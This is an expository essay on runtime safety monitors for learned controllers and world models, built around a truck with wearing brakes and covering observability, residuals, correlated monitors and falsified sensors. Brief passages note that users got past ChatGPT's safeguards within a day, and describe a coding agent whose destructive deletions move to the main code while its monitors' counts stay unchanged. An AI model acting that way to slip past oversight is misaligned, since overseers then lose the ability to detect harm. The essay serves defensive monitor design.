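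Until adaptation has finished, the filter must also allow for the remaining error. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) applies the safety limits to a known reference model while an adaptive controller makes the real machine follow it. The filter must include bounds on the parameter error and on how far the machine strays from the reference. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (2025) adjusts the filter according to the current error. Neither approach can restore braking force that the truck has lost.

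A simpler measure is to give the model an expiry date, after which nobody may rely on it without a new brake test. At the assumed rate of wear, a 30-day limit would keep the stopping distance below 10.7 metres and leave about a third of the buffer. But brakes wear with use, so a limit on the number of stops would be safer than a date. If the controller learns to make twice as many hard stops, the buffer runs out on day 23, a week before the model expires. The yard loses driving time to each test, and a complex model also takes time to retrain. *BALLAST* estimates two to four days but does not test the estimate.

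### Guarantees based on an explicit world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader approach, guaranteed safe AI, which makes the world model an explicit part of the safety argument. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to bound the probability that it does not. Because the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, the definition requires the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and to overestimate the dangers where feasible. For the truck, the model might give only a range for deceleration, from 3.5 to 5 m/s², and the verifier would have to prove the chosen gap safe for every value in that range.

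Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A million miles of safe driving is evidence about future miles only if conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous vehicles. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

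Changing conditions can invalidate a world model just as they invalidate test results. The model's advantage is that its assumptions are explicit. An engineer who reads that deceleration must be at least 3.5 m/s² knows what to measure, but couldn't learn this from a record of safe miles. This helps only with assumptions that somebody wrote down. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that calibrating a model's probabilities cannot make it account for a hazard it has no way to represent. For example, a truck model with a range for brake strength but no variable for oil on the ground could not represent an oil spill. The researchers recommend keeping the world model separate from the mechanism that enforces constraints, and checking during operation whether the critical assumptions still hold.

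*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that engineers can analyse formally and that agents correct as they gain experience. The paper is a research agenda based on partial results and does not yet offer a working system.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme to develop guaranteed safe AI with £59 million. The programme, initially led by Dalrymple, originally aimed to demonstrate AI with quantitative guarantees in physical settings. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a phase to build specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has since dropped a planned call for cyber-physical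 applications, in which software controls physical processes. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, while the physical projects it had already funded run to their scheduled end.

*Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 thesis by Ammann, the programme's current director, sets out the new plan. Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The plan includes a runtime monitor that checks whether new observations are consistent with the world model. Physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller remain a later goal, but the programme is due to end in late 2027. Software is an easier place to start because code does not wear out after someone has verified it.

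## When safe and unsafe states look the same to the sensors

A monitor with the right limit and accurate models of both new and worn brakes may still be unable to detect which kind a truck has, because routine stops produce the same speed and gap readings with either. At a gap of 11 metres, only the truck with worn brakes has to drop back. The monitor must make the same decision for both trucks, so that decision is wrong for one of them.

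### A lower bound on error

Wan and colleagues express this limit as an inequality that holds for every possible check. Take two states, $x$ (new brakes) and $x'$ (worn brakes), and an action that is viable in $x$ but not in $x'$, such as keeping the 11-metre gap. The risk $\alpha$ is the probability that the check admits a nonviable action when the brakes are worn. The lost usefulness $\beta$ is the probability that it refuses the 11-metre gap when the brakes are new. The total-variation distance $\delta$ measures how much the readings differ between the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to the same event in the readings. It is 0 if the readings follow the same distribution in both states, and 1 if they always reveal which state the truck is in. Then

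$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

The check admits the action with probability $1-\beta$ when the brakes are new and at most $\alpha$ when they are worn, because admitting it is then an error. Its decision depends only on its readings and possibly on random numbers, so the two probabilities can differ by at most $\delta$. Therefore $1-\beta \le \alpha+\delta$, which rearranges to the inequality.

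Suppose the distance is 0.2. Someone guessing from the readings which of two equally likely trucks produced them would then be right at most 60 per cent of the time. If the yard wants the check to allow the 11-metre gap for 90 per cent of trucks with new brakes, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the risk is at least $1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.7$. Reducing the risk to 0.1 would require a check that refuses the gap to at least 70 per cent of trucks with new brakes. A risk of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of a crash, because a truck can follow too closely for weeks before the vehicle ahead stops suddenly.

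During routine stops the distance is zero, so a check with 90 per cent usefulness has a risk of at least 0.9. The proof applies to any check, so a larger neural network or more training data cannot lower this limit. The limit also doesn't depend on how rare worn brakes are. If one truck in a hundred has them, a check that admits every truck is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but it misses every truck with worn brakes.

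Repeated readings help only if each one carries some information. For readings with independent, normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues show that the distance after $T$ readings is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}s\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ is the largest difference any permitted test can produce between the two states' average readings, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Suppose worn brakes respond slightly late even in light braking, which shifts the average reading by 0.02 standard deviations. After 100 stops the distance is at most 0.1, and after 2,500 it is at most 0.5. If the shift is zero, the distance stays at zero however many readings the monitor takes.

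### Information lost after the sensor

A monitor can also lose a difference that its sensors have picked up. Many learned controllers use an encoder to compress camera images into a list of numbers called a latent, and some safety filters read only this latent. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that such a filter must make an error whenever a safe and an unsafe state share a latent and the filter has to judge the same action in both. A second encoder may recover a difference in the sensor readings that the first one discarded, but no further processing can help if the readings are identical.

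The researchers tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball to a goal past a block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. Within each of 600 pairs of scenes, only the block's position differed, and the same push was safe in one scene but led to a collision in the other. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2 per cent of all hazardous actions.

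| Source of the filter's latent | Scene pairs told apart | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the 2 per cent target to within sampling error, yet the first accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards that the block caused. Most hazards involved only the walls, so the first filter's failures on the block had little effect on its average. The separate encoder received the same images and preserved the difference. With its filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, compared with 39 and 32 per cent for the other two. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent, but 48 per cent of all runs ended in a collision, compared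 with 7 per cent with the separate encoder. These results come from one maze and one world model.

Mootz and colleagues also measure how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a given latent. They group similar latents and actions into cells and calculate the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these safe actions to avoid accepting any hazard in the data. The share was 96 to 97 per cent for the first design and 44 to 46 per cent for the separate encoder. Smaller cells give lower shares, so the measure is useful for comparing latents at the same cell size but does not give a fixed value for each latent.

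In other cases the sensor itself is inadequate. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and its safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only a colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

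Accuracy alone would have made this problem hard to notice. A simple classifier using the colour images correctly labelled 87 per cent of test samples as safe or overheated, but most samples were safe. When the researchers gave the two classes equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63 per cent, not far above guessing.

### How much of the state a monitor needs

Control engineers call a system observable if its commands and sensor readings are enough to reconstruct its entire state. For a linear system, let $x$ be the list of $n$ state variables, $u$ the commands and $y$ the readings, with

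$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx.$$

The readings reveal $Cx$. Once the known effect of the commands has been subtracted, their successive rates of change reveal $CAx$, $CA^2x$ and so on. Stacking these matrices gives the observability matrix

$$\mathcal O = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix},$$

and the system is observable exactly when $\operatorname{rank}\mathcal O = n$.

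A monitor rarely needs the whole state. Functional observability requires only that the readings and commands determine a chosen quantity $z = Fx$. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, give the condition

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} \mathcal O \\ F \end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}\mathcal O,$$

which means that the chosen quantity is already a combination of what the readings reveal. In one of their examples, a network has ten variables and the observability matrix has rank nine, so part of the state stays hidden. The variable of interest can still be reconstructed.

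Suppose the truck is approaching a parked trailer and has only a gap sensor. Its state consists of the gap, its speed and the temperature of its cargo. The sensor gives the gap, and the rate at which the gap shrinks gives the speed, but neither depends on the temperature, so the system is not observable. The gap and the speed are still functionally observable, and a stopping-distance check needs only those two.

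If the hidden variable is the strongest deceleration the brakes can deliver, instead of the cargo temperature, functional observability fails. The sensor doesn't reveal this limit in routine driving either, but the check uses it to calculate the stopping distance. The rank test strictly applies only to linear systems, and a limit on braking makes the truck nonlinear. During a hard stop, the limit affects the speed, so the sensor can reveal it. Whether the monitor can estimate the limit therefore depends on how hard the truck brakes.

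For large networks, Montanari and colleagues replace the matrix calculation with a diagram of which variables influence which. A chain of influence must lead from each variable of interest to some sensor. If each of these variables also influences its own rate of change, these chains are enough for almost all connection strengths. Light braking breaks the chain from the truck's maximum deceleration to its gap sensor.

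### When extra sensors stop helping

The rank test ignores noise, which can make a difference hard to detect even when the system is observable. Averaging several sensors reduces the noise, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse groups of monitors that watch AI agents. If each of $N$ monitors has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

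$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $r\sigma^2$. No number of additional monitors of the same kind can push it lower.

Suppose the truck makes one hard stop, and its deceleration sensors each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The sensors share a vibrating frame, so their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging five sensors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.30 m/s², averaging twenty reduces it to 0.24, and no number of sensors would reduce it below 0.22. If the errors were independent, averaging twenty sensors would reduce it to 0.11.

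This floor also limits how accurately the monitor can decide. On day 100, it has to distinguish a deceleration of 4 m/s² from one of 5 m/s². If the errors are normally distributed, an unlimited number of these sensors gives a distance $\delta$ of about 0.97, so the error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must add up to at least 0.03. On day 46, when the 11-metre gap first becomes too short, the decelerations differ by only 0.46 m/s², and the error rates add up to at least 0.30 even with unlimited sensors.

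Nagaraj and Lee point out that shared noise slows detection without preventing it. Vibration changes from one stop to the next, so averaging over many hard stops would improve the estimate. Averaging would not remove a shared error that never changes, such as the effect of a sloping test strip.

Some changes do not affect any monitor's reading. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations but do not record their targets. If the agent makes the same number of deletions in the main code instead of a scratch copy, the count stays the same. A monitor that records the target of each operation would help detect this change, but more counters would not.

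### Sensors that report falsely

Random errors tend to average out, but deliberately false readings need not. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studies a learned controller that manages the load on the cells of a mobile phone network. Its monitor uses measurements from customers' phones, which could be false, and from counters inside the base stations, which the phones cannot falsify.

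Suppose up to $q$ measurement channels may report arbitrary values, and the monitor is not told which ones. Al-Eryani considers a monitor that intervenes on the learned controller only after the system has left a trigger region inside the safe set. Such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the safety-relevant quantity remains functionally observable after any $2q$ channels are removed.

The condition must hold after any $2q$ channels are removed because two explanations of the same readings may each assume that a different group of $q$ channels is false. Only the remaining channels can distinguish the two explanations. For example, if a truck has three distance sensors and at most one is false, the two that agree give the right distance. Any one of the three is enough to measure the distance, so the condition holds after any two are removed. If the truck has only two sensors and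 they read 11 and 20 metres, the monitor cannot identify the false one.

The proof assumes a linear model, noiseless measurements and an immediate switch to a working fallback. Its "only if" half also assumes that the learned controller can drive the system into the states that the remaining channels cannot reveal. If the controller cannot do this, the system may be safe even though the condition fails.

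The guarantee fails abruptly because the error rate from false readings does not rise gradually. While the condition holds, every state that could explain the readings is on the same side of the limit. When it fails, a safe and an unsafe state can produce identical readings, so the distance $\delta$ between those readings is zero, and quieter sensors or faster computers do not change it.

The number of false channels the monitor can tolerate depends on what it has to protect. Al-Eryani's reference network has six cells in a ring, with six phone-derived channels and two trusted counters. If the load on every cell must stay within its limit, the monitor tolerates one false channel. If only one cell matters, it tolerates two, and if only the total load matters, it tolerates three. Narrowing the requirement does not always help, because the monitor still tolerates only one when the limit applies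 to every second cell.

Adding a third trusted counter makes a much larger difference. If any of the nine channels might be false, the monitor tolerates two false channels. If only the six phone-derived channels can be false, it tolerates all six being false, because the whole state can be determined from the three counters alone. With two counters, the monitor tolerated only one false channel, whether or not it was known which channels to trust.

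These numbers apply to one small simulated network and depend on where the counters are placed. Two neighbouring counters allowed two false channels, while two on opposite sides of the ring allowed only one. An error in the model can also make the result look better than it is. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to simulated data, an error of about 0.14 per cent raised the calculated number of tolerable false channels from one to three, because it made a completely hidden direction seem barely observable. Al-Eryani therefore recommends counting a direction as observable only if its effect on the readings exceeds a stated minimum, which gave the correct answer of one.

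### Ways out and their costs

The yard can make the two states easier to tell apart, choose actions that are safe in both, or prevent the unsafe state from arising. It can do the last by replacing the brake pads before wear uses up the 1-metre buffer. The monitor no longer has to detect worn brakes, but the yard pays for more frequent replacements, and safety depends on doing every one on time.

A new sensor is useful only if its readings differ between the two states. Worn brakes need more pressure for the same deceleration, so a brake-pressure sensor could reveal them even in light braking. But a heavy trailer also needs more pressure, so the yard would have to weigh the trailers as well, and would then have two more instruments to buy, calibrate and repair.

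Using an extra sensor only during training costs less than also deploying it, but gives the monitor less information. Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera, but it intervened earlier on average, and at more variable temperatures, than the filter with the camera. It had learned how to respond to overheating but still could not determine the wax's temperature.

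A deliberate test action makes the existing sensors more informative. Suppose the truck brakes at full force on an empty stretch of road, and the error in its measured deceleration has a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s². On day 100, the readings for new and worn brakes are four standard deviations apart, and $\delta$ rises from 0 to about 0.95. An alarm threshold halfway between them, at 4.5 m/s², would miss 2.3 per cent of trucks with worn brakes and stop 2.3 per cent of those with new ones. The test takes time, adds wear and may shift the load. It also needs enough clear road for the truck to stop safely if the brakes are worn, and its result becomes less reliable as the brakes wear further.

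If the yard can afford neither, the monitor can act as if the worse state held. Trucks with new brakes would then have to keep the 13.5-metre gap that allows for worn brakes, and would lose deliveries for no benefit.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect in a task where a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They set the filter's threshold to allow spills in about 12 per cent of runs with a full bottle. In 50 such runs, the robot spilled rice 14 per cent of the time, both with a camera alone and with a touch sensor added. With an empty bottle, the filter needlessly stopped 82 per cent of pours with the camera alone and 40 per cent with both sensors. Taking these rates at face value, $\alpha+\beta$ was 0.96 with the camera alone and 0.54 with both sensors. The inequality then implies that the distance between full and empty bottles was at least 0.04 with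 the camera alone and 0.46 with both sensors.

Al-Eryani proves that a similar strategy preserves safety even when more channels are false than the earlier guarantee allows. The monitor computes every state consistent with the readings and switches to the fallback if any of them lies outside the trigger region. If the readings are poor enough, at least one of these states is always outside the region, so the learned controller never runs.

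This caution works only if the true state is among those the monitor considers and the monitor acts while at least one action is still safe in all of them. If it waits until the truck, moving at 10 m/s, is 11 metres from a parked trailer, even full braking is safe only with the better brakes.

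## Prediction errors as a warning, and how feedback hides them

During routine stops, the brake command can reveal wear that doesn't show in the speed and gap readings. New brakes slow the truck at 5 m/s² under a full command and at 2 m/s² under a 40 per cent command. On day 100, the worn brakes need a 50 per cent command to reach 2 m/s² (all the truck's numbers are illustrative). New brakes would have delivered 2.5 m/s² at that command, so a monitor that records the command can calculate that the worn brakes deliver 0.5 m/s² less than new ones.

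This shortfall is a residual. Residuals are the most direct sign of an outdated model because they compare the model's predictions with what happened. They require no records of earlier failures and can expose faults that nobody anticipated. *A Review of Brake Performance Monitoring Systems* (McCarthy, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check, which the truck manufacturer DAF builds into its braking system. It calculates the expected deceleration whenever the truck brakes and warns the driver if the actual deceleration is too low.

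### How engineers build a residual

A raw difference between prediction and measurement responds to more than faults. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity would take about 0.5 m/s² from the truck's deceleration even with new brakes. Nyberg, in *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems*, explains how to remove such effects when the sensor readings $y$ follow a linear model:

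$$y = G(s)u + H(s)d + L(s)f.$$

Here $u$ stands for the known commands, $d$ for the unknown disturbances and $f$ for the fault. The transfer functions $G$, $H$ and $L$ describe how each affects the readings over time. In a stable system, their values at $s=0$ give the eventual effect of a constant input. Engineers combine readings and commands into a residual $r$ so that $u$ and $d$ cancel but $f$ does not.

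Cancelling a disturbance requires extra sensors. If the truck measures only its deceleration, any combination of measurements that cancels the effect of an unknown slope also cancels the effect of brake wear. A tilt sensor solves this by measuring the slope. Many of the commercial brake monitors that McCarthy and colleagues reviewed measure the slope and correct for it, while others discard stops on steep roads.

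Nyberg calls a fault detectable if engineers can build a residual that responds to the fault but not to known commands or disturbances. A fault is strongly detectable if some stable residual of this kind keeps responding to the fault when it is constant. If $R(s)$ is the transfer function from the fault to the residual, detectability requires that $R(s)$ is not zero everywhere, and strong detectability requires $R(0) \neq 0$.

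### A fault whose effect fades

Nyberg's first example shows how a fault can meet only the weaker definition. A system has two sensors:

$$y_1 = \frac{1}{s+1}u + \frac{s}{s+2}d + \frac{s+1}{s+3}f, \qquad y_2 = \frac{1}{s+1}u + \frac{s}{s+2}d + \frac{1}{s+3}f.$$

The command and the disturbance affect both sensors equally, so subtracting one reading from the other removes them:

$$r = y_1 - y_2 = \frac{s}{s+3}f.$$

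The fault is detectable, but $s/(s+3)$ is zero at $s=0$, so the fault is not strongly detectable. If the fault jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the residual is $r(t) = e^{-3t}$. It jumps to 1, falls to 0.05 after one unit of time and then decays toward 0, although the fault is still present. Nyberg describes such an effect as "only a short pulse".

Each sensor reading stays shifted by one third, but a steadily growing disturbance could cause the same shift in both readings, so the monitor cannot attribute it to the fault. Every other stable residual for this system is a filtered version of the same difference, so its response to a constant fault also fades.

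A slowly growing fault is even harder to detect. If $f$ increases at a constant rate $k$, the residual settles at $k/3$, so it depends on the fault's growth rate, not its size. With time in seconds, a fault that grows by 0.01 a day produces a residual of about $4\times10^{-8}$, which the noise of almost any sensor would hide.

The truck's brake wear has a lasting effect, so a monitor that receives the brake command and the slope can detect the shortfall in braking at every stop, however long ago the wear began. Feedback control, gentle driving and a monitor that updates its own baseline can still hide that shortfall.

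### Feedback moves the evidence into the command

The truck's planner requests a deceleration, and a low-level brake control raises the brake command until the measured deceleration matches the request. If the brakes have lost a fraction $\delta$ of their strength, the command rises by a factor of $1/(1-\delta)$, and the truck still slows exactly as requested. On day 100 the command is a quarter higher than with new brakes.

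A residual that compares the requested deceleration with the measured one therefore stays at zero in routine driving. It changes only when the planner requests more than 4 m/s² and the command reaches its limit. If the monitor instead predicts the deceleration from the brake command, a stop at deceleration $a$ gives

$$r = a - \frac{a}{1-\delta} = -\frac{a\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is −0.5 m/s² for a routine stop on day 100. Both monitors can use the same brake model and the same speed sensor. They differ only in which signal they treat as the input.

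Control engineers have found the same problem in standard fault detectors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *A class of observer-based fault diagnosis schemes under closed-loop control*, studied detectors that run a model alongside the system and correct it with sensor readings. They found that some of these detectors fail under proportional-integral control, a common form of feedback that keeps adjusting the command until the error disappears. They redesigned the detectors and proved that the new residuals behave exactly as they would with known control inputs.

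An accident in 1985 shows how feedback can mislead people as well. A China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power, and the uneven thrust began to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel to the left. For about a minute and a half, a deflection of 6 to 10 degrees kept the wings roughly level. In nearly three minutes, the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the airspeed, only the wheel showed that the problem was getting worse, and the captain was neither holding nor watching it.

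The autopilot could not use the rudder and eventually ran out of control authority. When the captain disconnected it, the wheel was about 23 degrees to the left and the aircraft had already rolled past 45 degrees to the right. The captain regained stable flight only at 9,500 feet, and two people suffered serious injuries. The NTSB named the captain's distraction and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, but also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The yard truck's brake control would hide the wear in the same way until an emergency stop required more than the brakes could deliver.

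Monitoring the command helps, but feedback also passes sensor noise into the command. In *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*, Sun and Qin (2018) simulated a process in which a fault shifted the average command to −2.05, just outside alarm limits of −2 and 2. With the controller running, noise made the command vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1, so nearly half of the faulty samples stayed inside the limits. When they set the controller's gain to zero, the command stopped varying and every faulty sample crossed the limit.

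Sun and Qin used the same shift size in both cases, so noise alone caused the misses. The yard cannot switch off its brake control to get a cleaner signal, but it can average the residual over many stops.

### Gentle braking reveals little

How many stops the yard needs depends on how hard the truck brakes. Let $p$ be the brake command as a fraction of full force, and let $g$ be the deceleration at full force, which is 5 m/s² for new brakes. Each stop then gives a measured deceleration of $gp$ plus noise. On day 100 the residual is $-p$ m/s², so it is 1 m/s² in size during a full stop but only 0.1 m/s² at a tenth of full force. If the noise is independent from stop to stop with standard deviation $\sigma$, the least-squares estimate of $g$ has variance

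$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

A stop at a tenth of full force therefore gives only a hundredth as much information about $g$ as a stop at full force. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 m/s², estimating $g$ with a standard error of 0.1 m/s² takes 7 stops at full force, 25 at half force, or 625 at a tenth of full force.

The stops must also differ in braking force. Suppose the deceleration sensor has a small constant error of unknown size. If the truck always brakes equally hard, the monitor cannot distinguish the sensor error from a change in the brakes, even after a thousand stops. If half the stops use 30 per cent of full force and the other half use 50 per cent, reaching the same standard error takes about 625 stops. With commands of 10 and 90 per cent, it takes about 40. Engineers call this variation in the inputs "excitation".

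Commercial monitors have the same shortage of informative data. McCarthy and colleagues found nine systems on the market for truck trailers that compare the braking pressure the driver demands with the resulting deceleration. The systems discard braking events that are too gentle, typically those below about 70 to 100 kilopascals, and events in which the pressure varies too much. Depending on the system, a valid result takes about 100 to 1,000 suitable events. The software then extrapolates to a pressure of 650 kilopascals, which can miss a weakness that appears only under hard braking.

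The British industry standard for these systems, *Electronic braking performance monitoring system (EBPMS)*, requires a margin of error below 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A system must also report when it has too little data for a result. Without that report, an operator might conclude from a month without alarms that the brakes were sound, when the truck had never braked hard enough to test them.

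Gentle driving can cause brake weakness as well as hide it. McCarthy and colleagues describe "sleeping brakes", whose pads are not worn out but lose friction because they rarely get hot enough. The researchers expect this problem to become more common with electric vehicles, which slow down mainly by using their motors as generators. If operators notice early enough, a period of hard braking can restore the pads.

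Some braking systems already avoid the problem by braking one axle harder instead of all axles gently. An automated vehicle could use a similar manoeuvre to test each axle or wheel separately, which current monitors cannot do. McCarthy and colleagues caution that developers would first have to show such tests are safe on public roads.

A test input can also be small if the monitor has time to gather evidence. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) describes a method that adds a signal of limited energy to a system under feedback control. In a simulation with five candidate models whose parameter values differed by at most 2 per cent, the method identified the correct one after 400 time steps. For the truck, varying the braking slightly during ordinary stops might similarly replace some of the full-force tests, although a heavier trailer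 could still look like weaker brakes.

### A baseline that follows the drift

Many monitors compare the residual with a baseline, because no model is perfect and even a healthy machine has some prediction error. Conditions also change for harmless reasons, such as new tyres, so engineers may let the baseline follow recent residuals:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \lambda(r_t - b_t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the speed of adaptation. The monitor raises an alarm when $r_t$ is too far from $b_t$.

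In the yard's full-force morning tests, the residual grows in magnitude by 0.01 m/s² a day, and its distance from the moving baseline approaches $0.01/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that distance never exceeds 0.1 m/s², so the alarm, set at 0.3 m/s², never triggers, even after the brakes have lost half their strength. With a fixed baseline, the same alarm triggers on day 30. With slower adaptation ($\lambda = 0.02$), it triggers on day 46, just as the truck's gap becomes too short.

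In continuous time, this adaptation multiplies the fault's effect by $s/(s+\lambda)$, the same form as in Nyberg's example. This factor removes the lasting effect of a constant fault, so the adapted residual responds only to changes in the fault. A fault that was strongly detectable in the original residual is therefore no longer strongly detectable in the adapted one.

Updating the braking figure in the truck's safety filter would also return the residual to zero, but the filter would then require a longer gap. If the monitor changes only its own baseline, the filter keeps using 5 m/s².

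The yard can keep the benefits of adaptation by also comparing the baseline with its value when the brakes were new. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the baseline reaches about −0.9 m/s² on day 100, a clear sign of wear. The reference has to change after a repair. McCarthy and colleagues found that some brake monitors let operators restart the calculation after maintenance. In the others, results from before the repair keep affecting the reported trend for a while.

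### A car that moves faster than its model predicts

If a residual is still detectable despite these problems, it can reveal errors that other warning signals miss. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. At each step, they compared the latent state the model had predicted with the one it inferred from the new camera image. This prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone.

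Two other signals barely reacted. Ensemble disagreement, which measures how much several learned predictors differ, stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because the predictors kept making the same wrong forecast. Value consistency compares a learned estimate of future safety with a second estimate calculated partly from the same learned function. It stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Both estimates came from training in the faulty world model, so they could agree while being wrong about the real motion.

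Cao and Bansal use the prediction error to make the safety filter more cautious. They draw a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius based on recent errors, and search it for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, a safety policy takes over. In the slippery zone, the growing error enlarged the ball and the filter steered the car away in time, while the cars with the other filters crashed.

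The radius adapts so that the error exceeds it at a chosen share of steps, 20 per cent in the robot experiments. Without a cap on the radius, this share would be between 18.3 and 21.7 per cent after 1,000 steps with those experiments' settings, however much the model's errors had grown. An alarm based on the share would therefore miss a lasting change. Evidence of the change is in the radius, which the filter uses directly. A cap prevents the search from including too many unrealistic states but also limits how large an error the filter can allow for.

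In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter failed least often and succeeded about as often as the others. Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by changing its time step or delaying its observations. Their filter still completed the most tasks, and it failed much less often than the value-consistency filter. A filter based on ensemble disagreement failed even less often, but it often stalled because it treated unfamiliar states as unsafe.

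Cao and Bansal also ran 480 hardware tests in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. For each of three conditions, the tests replayed 20 recorded throws that had succeeded and 20 that had failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, the filters based on prediction error and on ensemble disagreement rescued many of the failed throws, while the other two rescued few. When the observations were delayed by ten steps, about two-thirds of a second, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best. The replays did not change when the filter intervened, so they could not reproduce the stalling seen in the simulation.

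Prediction error can miss failures or detect them late. Like the latent filters that Mootz and colleagues tested, it depends on what the encoder keeps. If the encoder discards the vase's tilt, the predicted and inferred states can agree while the vase falls. The inferred state in Cao and Bansal's system also depends partly on the prediction, which could make the error smaller than it should be. And the error appears only after the model has made a wrong prediction, so the car must enter the slippery zone before the filter can react.

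### Slow drift in a simulated drone

The changes in those experiments were large and mostly sudden, whereas wear is gradual. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested a residual on slower faults in a simulated drone. One test added a slowly growing error to the drone's motion sensors, and another added small, irregular delays to its control loop. An external program predicted the drone's next state with a simplified model, measured the distance between the predicted and reported states, and averaged that distance over a short window.

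On average, the warning came 6.8 seconds before visible instability with the sensor error and 5.1 seconds before with the delays. Across all flight scenarios, the lead time ranged from 4.9 to 7.3 seconds. When the sensor-error alarm sounded, the median position error was still below 12 centimetres.

The drone's own state estimator also calculates residuals, but these stayed within normal bounds early in the sensor-error test because the estimator had gradually incorporated the false readings into its estimate of the drone's motion. The external program kept a fixed model and a fixed threshold, which it took from normal flights.

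The paper's introduction mentions a longer lead, with an alarm after about 12 seconds, compared with about 40 for a conventional detector. The results section reports only the lead of 5 to 7 seconds over visible instability, so that figure is better supported. This lead depends on how quickly the researchers increased the faults, so it cannot be used to predict how early a monitor would detect brake wear that develops over months. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 normal flights, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 14 per cent per flight, and the threshold itself was derived from normal flights.

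### What a residual leaves open

A residual measures how wrong a prediction was, and some wrong predictions are harmless. If the truck's model overestimated its acceleration rather than its braking by 0.5 m/s², the residual would be just as large, but the truck would only arrive a little late. In one of Cao and Bansal's hardware runs, the prediction error spiked when the tomato bounced as the arm grasped the dustpan, well before the dangerous part of the throw.

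To judge whether a prediction error is dangerous, the monitor has to relate it to a safety limit. Cao and Bansal use a learned safety value for this, but they train it in the same world model whose errors they want to correct. Their search helps if the value is roughly right for nearby states, but if it rates all of them as safe, searching a larger ball of states changes nothing. Researchers at the University of York argue more generally that accurate prediction is not enough for assurance, which also has to link uncertainty to the system's capabilities, operating assumptions and safety constraints.

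A residual can also stay small despite a serious fault that the prediction does not cover. McCarthy and colleagues analysed British inspection records for trailers with brake defects. Only 45 per cent of the failed tests included low overall braking efficiency, which is what current monitors measure. The rest had only other defects, which can include uneven braking between wheels or a weak parking brake. A trailer with one of these could still slow down exactly as the model predicted.

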